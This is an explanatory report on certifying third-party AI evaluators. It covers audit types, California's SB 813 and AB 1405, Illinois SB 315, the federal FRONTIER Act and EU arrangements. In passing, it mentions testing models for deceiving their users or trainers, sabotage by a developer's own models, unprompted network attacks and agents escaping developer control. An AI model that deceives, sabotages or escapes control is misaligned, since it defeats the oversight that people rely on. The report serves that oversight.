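# Certification of AI evaluators: who checks the testers, and how regulators can keep pace with AI labs

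## What AI evaluators do and what certifying them means

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or examines the safety practices of the companies that build them. Evaluators can be non-profits, commercial firms or government institutes. Certification is an official finding that an evaluator is fit to do this work. It can range from an entry on a public list to a licence that evaluators are legally required to hold.

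Governments have only just begun to certify evaluators of the most capable models. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws on this in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), a term also used in the proposed US FRONTIER Act. The other law creates a registry of evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposed alternatives to certification, including a single testing body, a government office that approves AI systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside the companies.

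### Three kinds of work

Suppose a developer has published a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. In the framework, the developer promises to test before each release whether the model can break into computer networks, and to restrict access to vetted customers if the model scores above a set threshold. An outside evaluator could do three distinct jobs here.

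The evaluator could test the model by setting up practice networks, letting the model attack them and counting the break-ins. This is a capability test, which government institutes distinguish from several other kinds of evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists propensity evaluations (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as attacking a network that nobody asked it to attack), red-team tests (adversarial attempts to find vulnerabilities), agentic evaluations (long tasks in which the model uses tools) and human uplift studies (comparisons of people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, only an internet search).

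Even the plain capability test depends heavily on the tester's skill. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly, so evaluators have to work at elicitation, their term for drawing out a model's best performance. A model may also score well because the test questions were in its training data. Two honest evaluators can therefore report different scores for the same model, and a certifying office that looks only at the scores will not know which to believe.

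The second job is a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what it promised in its own framework. The evaluator reads test logs and customer lists, talks to staff, and might find that the developer ran the network test before four of its last five releases. The evaluator doesn't have to judge whether the promise was a good one.

An adequacy assessment examines whether the company's framework is strong enough. A developer can keep every promise in a weak framework and still pass a compliance audit. For example, the company may have set its risk threshold so high that a model just below it could still shut down a hospital's computers, or it may treat customers as "vetted" once they tick a box. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists compliance and adequacy separately among the things an audit might cover.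 The first is whether processes, controls and performance are "as claimed", and the second is whether the system has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree". To judge the second, an evaluator needs a standard from outside the company, and such standards are still new for frontier AI.

The vocabulary is not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or company, and "audit" for work that includes both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and calls the wider examination of how a company builds its systems "assurance". A buyer who hears that a model "passed an audit" therefore learns little without knowing which kind of examination the auditor did.

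### Who does the work now

METR and Apollo Research are two frequently mentioned specialist evaluators. METR measures what AI agents can do by themselves on long tasks, and Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or train them. METR has also reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first frontier audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

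Government institutes also evaluate AI models. Their international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The commercial evaluators are audit, consulting and testing firms. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, though independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of it. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that checks algorithms, models and datasets. The market includes bias audits and risk assessments of ordinary business software, so its size is a poor guide to how many firms could examine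 a frontier lab.

Developers also test their own models, with better access and often more expertise than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, starts from this premise and says that outside assessment can "complement internal safety work" in appropriate contexts. This view has some merit, because an outsider who sees only the public product may miss problems that an engineer at the company would find quickly.

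Internal testing has two weaknesses that more effort inside the company will not fix. People who built a system together tend to share its blind spots. And the company that decides whether the model is safe to release also earns money from releasing it, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where in their account heavy reliance on the manufacturer's self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The paper's long author list includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that sell or perform evaluations and would gain from more demand for audits, but the argument from incentives does not depend on who makes it. Kim and colleagues record an objection that is harder to answer, which is that external auditors avoid the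 conflict of interest but may lack the data they need, and without it their independence is of little use.

### What surveys of the field have found

Researchers who survey AI auditing mostly find something looser than an outside professional working to a known standard, which is what the word "audit" suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, an August 2026 scoping review by Davis, Martin and Moon, started with 4,259 documents and kept 58. All 58 concern "system integration" audits, which examine how an AI model works with the data, software, people and other systems around it. The review compared these audits with three conditions taken from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process tied to a standard or certification framework, and evidence about the whole system when the risk lies in the whole system.

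The studies met the last condition largely because the reviewers had selected for it, but they did badly on the others. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, and more than half did not specify an auditor's role. Fewer than 5% of the 58 documents (at most two) cited an established standard or certification. Together, the studies proposed or used more than 28 auditing approaches to assess 33 qualities.

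The 5% figure applies to only one class of audit. The reviewers ran their searches in November 2024, mainly in academic databases. About two-thirds of the documents propose or conceptualise an audit method without applying an existing one. About a third deal with healthcare, while general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together account for less than 30%. The review is decent evidence of what researchers had written by 2024, but it is of little use for judging what METR does inside a lab today.

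Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators of frontier labs had only the access an ordinary user has, under confidential contracts written for each evaluation. Evaluators assess systems at a single point in time and seldom look at how the company governs itself. Participation is voluntary, and evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the landscape "fragmented" and the efforts "largely ad hoc". The UK Government found that certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them.

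*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independence requires more than freedom from the developer. An evaluator must be able to choose its methods and publish without undue influence, and must have the means to run and repeat its tests and the funding to continue. Not every government institute would meet this standard. In the international network's three published joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model itself.

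Standards have started to appear. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for checking whether an evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about method. The international network's July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators covers automated tests built on existing benchmarks. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which make up much of what a certifying office would most need to judge.

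Requiring audits does not fix this by itself. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### The chain of checking

A developer makes claims about its model, and an evaluator checks them. Under certification, a certifying office (a public body, or a body that acts for one) checks that the evaluator is competent and independent. Somebody, perhaps a legislature, a ministry or a court, also has to check the office.

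Other industries have used this arrangement for decades. *Conformity Assessment Information* (2005), from the US standards agency NIST, covers testing and certification, accreditation of those who do them, and finally "recognition of an accreditation program's capability". NIST ran a programme for this last step. As NIST described it in 2004, assessors visited each accrediting organisation, made it correct every failing before recognising it, and returned every two years, with some unannounced visits in between.

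Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors evaluate AI models under an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. This body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They argue against direct government evaluation because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the private sector's pace, and because one institution with all the oversight would hold too much power. They also argue against a purely private system, because unsupervised audits can decay into "compliance theater".

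### What the forms of certification mean

An office can certify an evaluator in four main ways, and they license very different conclusions.

| Form | What the office does | What a buyer can conclude | What a court can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Lists the evaluator after it makes the required disclosures | The evaluator has identified itself; its quality is unknown | It made those disclosures and may have to answer for false ones |
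| Designation | Names the evaluator as one whose work counts for a stated legal purpose | Its report will be accepted for that purpose | The report has whatever standing the law gives it |
| Accreditation | Examines its competence for a stated scope of work | It was competent at that work when the office looked | A recognised body found it competent, which helps show that hiring it was reasonable |
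| Licensing | Grants permission without which the work is unlawful | Every lawful seller has met the minimum | Working without a licence is itself a breach |

The details depend on each statute, and the forms of certification can be combined. For example, an office might designate only evaluators that an accreditation body has already examined. Designation is then meaningful evidence of an evaluator's quality, whereas it is almost no evidence if the office designates anyone who applies.

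The same words also mean different things in different places. In the British roadmap, professional registration is a serious test of an individual's skills against a professional standard, as in law or dentistry, and much more than a listing in a public register. In standards work, "certification" usually refers to a product, process or person, while the certifying organisation receives accreditation. The Standards Portal's *Glossary* defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that such a body is competent to carry out specific tasks.

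Certifying an evaluator is different from certifying an AI system. An evaluator's licence is no evidence that a particular model is safe, because the evaluator may have found the model dangerous or never tested it. The UK Government's plans leave out the certification of AI products. It is considering certifying individual assessors, their methods and their firms, and would start with individuals, partly because certifying a method now could imply a consensus that does not exist. The public may still confuse a certified evaluator with a certified product. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the common belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

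### Two problems for any scheme

The first problem is that each checker needs a checker. Developers have reasons to go easy on themselves, so evaluators check them. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* says the evaluators "must themselves be trusted". An office can certify them, but it may lack expertise or grow too close to the firms it certifies. The same doubt then applies to whoever supervises the office, and each added layer of supervision takes time.

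Approving an evaluator can also take longer than building a new model. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says a system that passed last month "may behave differently today" because developers change models and settings, and because the same input can give different outputs. An evaluator's certificate can also become outdated. A firm that proved its skill on chatbots may lack the skill to test agents that work unattended for days, and its certificate won't show this. The UK Government warns that certification is static and makes it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improves; in cybersecurity, the process has taken six months to a year on average.

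An office could certify evaluators faster by requiring less of them, but its approval would then be weaker evidence of their quality. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) describes a similar tradeoff. Strict rules on competence and independence could leave too few qualified evaluators to meet demand, while looser rules might increase the supply but lead to worse audits.

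## Choosing how much legal force the approval carries

A certification scheme can bind evaluators, developers, both or neither. The law may forbid evaluators to work without approval. It may also require developers to hire an evaluator, and it may reward those who do, for example by protecting them from lawsuits. Because these choices are separate, a state can regulate evaluators strictly without requiring any developer to hire one, as California has come close to doing.

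### A compulsory register with no test of quality

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, the Californian laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

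AB 1405 resembles a licensing law in that it makes unregistered work unlawful, but the agency does not check whether applicants are competent. Auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, and a buyer who sees it can conclude only that the firm completed the registration form.

The law requires registered auditors to staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills, follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, and list in their reports whatever they could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct on the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. But enforcement depends on complaints. A company that receives a flattering audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders seldom see enough of an audit to know it was poor. The register is failing if audited systems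 keep going wrong and the agency removes no auditors.

The register covers less than its name suggests, because it applies only to audits of legal compliance. An evaluator could presumably continue, without registering, to test whether a model can break into computer networks. An audit of whether a large developer followed its own frontier AI framework probably counts as a compliance audit, because California already requires these developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

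California does not require that audit, however. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, found that the state had never enacted a requirement for independent audits of AI systems, although legislators had tried several times. An early version of SB 53, the 2025 law that created the duty to publish frameworks, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, and an early version of a law on companion chatbots had a similar clause, but neither clause survived. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, in 2025 that bill covered only audits required by state statute, so the register would have had very little use at that point. The final version also covers audits that companies choose to buy.

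### What SB 813 lost before it became law

Under an early version of SB 813, from March 2025, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had an affirmative defence. It could have defeated any claim except one for intentional misconduct by showing that the certificate was in force at the time. The law firm Pillsbury described this to developers as a "certification shield".

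The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) was sceptical, arguing that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and forces injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. It also found the supervision weak. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one organisation and could not have modified that organisation's plan. The bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry and would have let applicants audit their own independence. Fathom, the AI policy organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified to certify. The bill's opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree on liability law.

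By May 2025 the bill had replaced the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). An affirmative defence ends an injured person's claim once the developer produces its certificate. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that the certified developer was careful, but the injured person can bring evidence that it was not.

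The January 2026 version of the bill dropped the protection. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't list it among that version's provisions, although its estimate of court costs still refers to the presumption. That version also had a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission designate the certifying bodies, which it renamed IVOs. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the framework now "lacks clear incentives".

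By June 2026 the bill had become mainly a scheme for setting standards. A seven-member commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for checking whether an AI system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard. The California Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies convene thousands of experts over many years. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or would in effect be regulations, since the bill did not settle which procedure the commission had to follow in adopting them.

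Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the commission nor the two tiers. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will draw on existing standards to set criteria for designating IVOs, and will convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO is now simply an auditor that the agency has found to have expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The law expressly allows developers not to hire one.

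Only one sentence of the legal protection remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This gives developers less than it may appear to, because a court might well have considered a serious audit relevant anyway. The sentence also isn't limited to audits with favourable results, so an injured person could try to use an audit against a developer who had ignored its warnings. Since the sentence doesn't mention IVOs, on its wording an ordinary registered auditor's report would have the same standing in court if it followed an identified standard, and IVO designation itself would add nothing.

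An auditor might still want the designation as a mark of quality, and a developer might want a designated auditor to reassure customers or insurers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws help businesses see which assessors are available, and called them a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". She also said audits work best when expectations are defined, which SB 813 leaves to the agency and its working groups. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but considered California's laws a step in the right direction.

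A voluntary scheme fails if the companies with the riskiest models don't use it. California may be slow to notice if that happens, because the law does not require IVOs to report how many developers hired them, or which ones. The annual reports they must send to the agency and the Legislature cover their methods, governance and funding.

### Accreditation for a stated scope

Accreditation, such as that offered by Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, is more informative than a general designation because it has a stated scope. If an evaluator is accredited only to test chatbots for harmful answers, a hospital buying an AI agent that orders drugs can see that it needs a different evaluator.

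The 2025 version of SB 813 lacked this limit. An applicant could tailor its plan to one segment of the AI market, but the Judiciary Committee's staff noticed that nothing would then have confined it to that segment. An organisation could have won designation with a good plan for medical software and then certified frontier models.

Governments can choose how much legal force accreditation has. AB 1405 requires auditors to list their accreditations in the public register, where a buyer could look for an auditor with the right scope. A stricter law could accept audits only from accredited firms. The scope of an accreditation has to be narrow enough to show which skills the auditor has. A category such as "general-purpose AI" would be too broad, because it would cover both a simple chatbot test and a month-long study of whether an agent can escape its developer's control, which call for very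 different skills.

### Required audits by unlicensed auditors

Illinois has taken the opposite approach from California, requiring developers to be audited but not licensing or designating the auditors. SB 315 applies to companies that develop large foundation models and have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. They must publish a frontier AI framework and hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It reports on any material departures from the law's requirements, the company's internal controls and its own conflicts of interest. The company then publishes a high-level summary.

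The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he intended to sign it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, already lists SB 315 among the state "statutes" that the Act is meant to displace. A Massachusetts Senate provision would also require audits without licensing the auditors.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which is good evidence that large developers can accept the requirement but weaker evidence that it will be demanding. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning in finance, where auditors have had decades to agree on one. But Davis and colleagues found that hardly any published work on AI auditing cites an established standard. A developer could therefore hire an undemanding auditor and still satisfy the law. If this happened, the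 evidence after a few years would be a run of reports that all find "substantial" compliance, written by a few firms that rarely lose a client.

A developer that promised little and delivered it would also pass, since Illinois requires no adequacy assessment.

### Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines both approaches. It sorts developers by size and increases outside scrutiny at each level. The revenue and spending figures cover the preceding 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

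| Tier | Who is in it | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly compliance audit by a competent third party, with no licence needed |
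| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit, plus continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have had licensed evaluators check both compliance and adequacy for every large developer. The new bill reserves the licence for judging adequacy at the biggest companies. This seems sensible, because checking test logs against a written promise is close to ordinary auditing, while deciding whether the promise was good enough takes expertise that few people have.

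The thresholds leave a gap because a developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no outside audit, even if it used a very powerful model internally.

The bill's test of adequacy is also hard to apply. The IVO assesses whether safeguards are strong enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An evaluator who knows how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks has no special ability to estimate what the model will do for medicine or productivity. Two competent IVOs could therefore agree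 about the danger but reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the benefits differently.

A bad report would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have to explain how it plans to respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A good report would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

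Six representatives from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current two-year session ends in January 2027. In September, senators were negotiating a separate bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, 2026).

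If the FRONTIER Act passed, states could not impose new duties on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Act would clearly override Illinois's compulsory audit. California's two laws might survive, since AB 1405 places its duties on auditors and SB 813 requires nothing of developers, although a court could read the Act more broadly. The earlier draft would have overridden far more. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws.

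### The European Union's routes

The EU regulates AI products and general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, differently. For products, the AI Act of 2024 relies partly on notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to assess goods before sale. AI inside a product such as a medical device generally goes through the assessment the product already needs. For most other uses the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the company may assess its own system. Biometric systems need a notified body if the company has not fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Where a notified body is compulsory, its certificate has more force than anything in the American schemes, because the company cannot lawfully sell the system without it.

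General-purpose models don't go through notified bodies. Developers of the most powerful ones can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), whose safety chapter commits them to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models alongside their own staff. No public office approves these evaluators. The code describes what "qualified" means, and the developer initially decides who qualifies. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. Signing is voluntary, but developers that decline must show that they meet the Act's obligations another way.

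The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. Because the Commission chooses the evaluator, a developer cannot pick a lenient one. But the power is meant for particular investigations, not routine checks.

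### When the state does the testing

A government could test the models itself instead of certifying evaluators. The United States began doing something like this in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

It soon became doubtful that the US review was voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an order that offers the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United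 States now has a licensing system in practice. That conclusion is hard to dispute, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will think carefully before declining a voluntary review.

The advantages of state testing are that a government can use secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, doesn't depend on the developer for its income, and can act on what it finds. Brundage and colleagues' objections about hiring and concentrated power still apply, and the American experience adds a legal difficulty. When a government restricts models under powers written for another purpose, such as export control, a developer cannot easily tell what standard its model has to meet, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applied the same standard to everyone.

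Under the FRONTIER Act, private IVOs would do the routine assessment and the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to intervene. A first emergency order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Trahan's office describes this process as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If courts read the Act that way, the government could not use export controls for that purpose again.

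State testing is still necessary alongside private evaluation, because a government that never tests a model has no independent way of telling whether the evaluators it approves are any good. A government could follow the Commission's approach and keep a small capacity for its own tests, or appoint experts when it doubts a result.

### Whether approval should protect developers from lawsuits

The original SB 813 offered legal protection because developers who don't have to hire an evaluator need some other reason to let one in, and company lawyers worried about lawsuits have a lot of influence. In January 2026 Fathom was still presenting the bill as a "convergence of legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment". TechNet's complaint about missing incentives suggests that Fathom had understood the industry correctly. Fathom hopes to become a certifier itself,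 so its argument should be examined carefully, but the argument does not depend on that hope.

A full defence makes a lenient certificate as valuable as a strict one. Suppose a developer expects $20 million in claims a year. A strict certifier will demand $15 million of safety work, and a lenient one will demand $1 million. If either certificate defeats every claim, the developer saves $5 million with the strict certifier and $19 million with the lenient one. It will choose the lenient one, and the strict certifier will have to relax its standards or lose its customers, even if nobody is corrupt.

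Now suppose that injured people can challenge the certificate, and that the strict one holds up in court nine times out of ten and the lenient one only once in ten. The strict certificate now saves $18 million in claims and costs $15 million, a gain of $3 million. The lenient one saves $2 million and costs $1 million, a gain of $1 million, so the strict certificate is the better buy. The numbers are invented and leave out the accidents that the safety work would prevent, but the example illustrates why the move from a defence to a presumption did more than weaken developers' protection. It also gave them a reason to care how good their evaluator is, because plaintiffs can test the certificate in court.

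This works only if courts can tell a good audit from a bad one, and few judges or juries could do so unaided. Published standards would help, because the injured person's lawyer could then show which steps the auditor skipped. SB 813 in its final form gives weight only to audits done to an identified standard, but the weight is so slight that it probably won't persuade many developers to buy an audit they didn't already want. A state determined to keep audits voluntary could reasonably go back to the presumption once it had standards courts could use. Doing so earlier would reward developers for certificates that nobody can yet judge.

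The FRONTIER Act protects evaluators instead. If a model causes a catastrophe, the licensed IVO that assessed it would be immune from claims over the losses, unless the victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is a decent argument for this, since a small evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster or easily insure against one, and without protection the best evaluators might refuse the work. Developers would remain liable, so they would still have a reason to be careful. But the threat of a lawsuit helps keep auditors diligent, and removing it would leave the certifying office to deter careless work almost alone.

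### Requiring audits before good auditors exist

The California Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups opposed AB 1405, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and saying it lacked standards for audits, rules for auditors and the resources for complex work. They wanted auditors to be independent professionals with certified credentials who would face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee's staff took this as a sign that California's audit requirements kept failing because the state had no framework for deciding who could do the audits.

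The groups were right that the field is immature, but their argument can delay audits indefinitely. Firms won't train specialists for work that nobody has to buy, and legislators won't require the work until the specialists exist. The Chamber also opposed every version of SB 813 that would have built part of the missing framework, whether through private certifiers or a public commission. Even if each of those designs was poor, the field still needs a first framework.

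Several of the schemes have ways to start while evaluators are scarce. SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors first and leave any requirement to hire them for later, as Bogen expects. The EU code excuses a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator and found none, which is fair but encourages a half-hearted search. The FRONTIER Act takes a better approach. Its duty to hire a licensed IVO begins a year after the government licenses the first one that has room for a client, so no developer has to hire an IVO before any is available. The congressional auditor would also report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. However, a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer, so the early years could bring queues or rushed work.

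Anthropic's position has changed as the technology has advanced. In 2024 the company expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was too early to settle the standards and wanted to learn from prototypes. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and compared frontier models to aircraft. He called for qualified third parties to test models above a computing threshold, checking for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also called for power to block any model that fails. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's accompanying framework would give developers six months to engage an evaluator and would tie penalties to global revenue.

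Six months would be very short if every developer needed an evaluator able to do all this. It is more plausible for the narrower task in Anthropic's framework, where the evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report and publishes its disagreements. A legislature can therefore start a mandate sooner by requiring less at first. But the weaker requirement could become permanent, because developers will have adapted to it and the evaluators who sell the reviews will have no reason to ask for more.

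### Whom a licence shuts out

A licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but often also competent ones who lack the staff to handle the paperwork. Much of the best work on AI models comes from university groups and small non-profits. A laboratory of six researchers may know more about one kind of biological risk than any accounting firm, but it probably has no compliance department. AB 1405 requires auditors to pay an annual fee and keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's own standards automatically satisfies the law's rules on independence and on reports about the subjects it covers. Those standards are serious, and this exemption spares firms from following two sets of rules, but it also favours large firms whose experience is mostly in finance.

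SB 813 tries to keep auditing open to more kinds of organisation by expressly allowing academic institutions and non-profits to be auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, so the six researchers could do the biology part while a larger firm handled the rest. They would still have to meet the IVO's rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for their share of the work, and they would depend on licensed firms for access to the labs.

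Under the bill, a group like METR could still test models without a licence, through private agreements with developers. But a lab that already had to pay for a licensed assessment might be less willing to arrange a second one, and the unlicensed group would not have the IVO's immunity. If the number of independent tests fell after licensing began, or every very large developer used the same one or two IVOs, the licence would be too restrictive. Another risk is choosing the wrong people early. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators against "prematurely creating expectations" about the rules and who certifies compliance. Once a few firms hold licences, they have an interest in keeping the requirements close to what they already do.

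In June Anthropic wanted governments to explore licensing evaluators, but the confidential bill it was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, did not include a licence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

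Dropping the licence would admit the university groups and spare everyone the wait for an office to approve them. But in practice the developer would then decide whether an evaluator is qualified, and a court or regulator would object only afterwards. This may be tolerable for a compliance audit, because another auditor can compare the same records with the same promises and expose a bad report. An adequacy assessment depends far more on the evaluator's judgement, and a developer choosing among unlicensed evaluators could look for one whose judgement it liked. A licence is therefore most useful for adequacy assessments, provided the office granting it can recognise a good evaluator.

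## Testing whether an evaluator is competent

An applicant can offer a certifying office five kinds of proof: its staff's credentials, a written account of its methods, a management system that outsiders have inspected, reports from past work, and its score on a test the office sets. Only the test requires the applicant to find something the office already knows is there. The test is also the most expensive of the five, and neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act requires it.

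Past work is hard to interpret as a substitute for a test. If an evaluator reports that a model is safe and nothing goes wrong, the evaluator may have worked carefully or may have missed a danger that has not surfaced. Catastrophes are rare enough that a poor evaluator could work for years before one exposed it. The applicant also chooses which reports to show, and Brundage and colleagues note that confidential contracts sometimes hide even the evaluator's identity. An office would learn more from problems the applicant found and the developer confirmed, and from problems the applicant missed and somebody else found later. Few applicants will volunteer their misses, so the office should request them on the application form.

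### The application files in California and Congress

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write its application requirements, but section 8898.1, in the text on GovBuddy, already outlines them. An applicant must submit its qualifications; the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use; information addressing the agency's criteria for designation; and any documents the agency needs to verify the rest. When setting those criteria, the agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics, and whether it has people with enough technical expertise. The remaining factors it must consider are conflicts of interest and independence.

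The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a fuller file. Under section 3(c)(2)(A), an applicant for an IVO licence must submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it
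- how it would keep its methods up to date as frontier models and the companies behind them change
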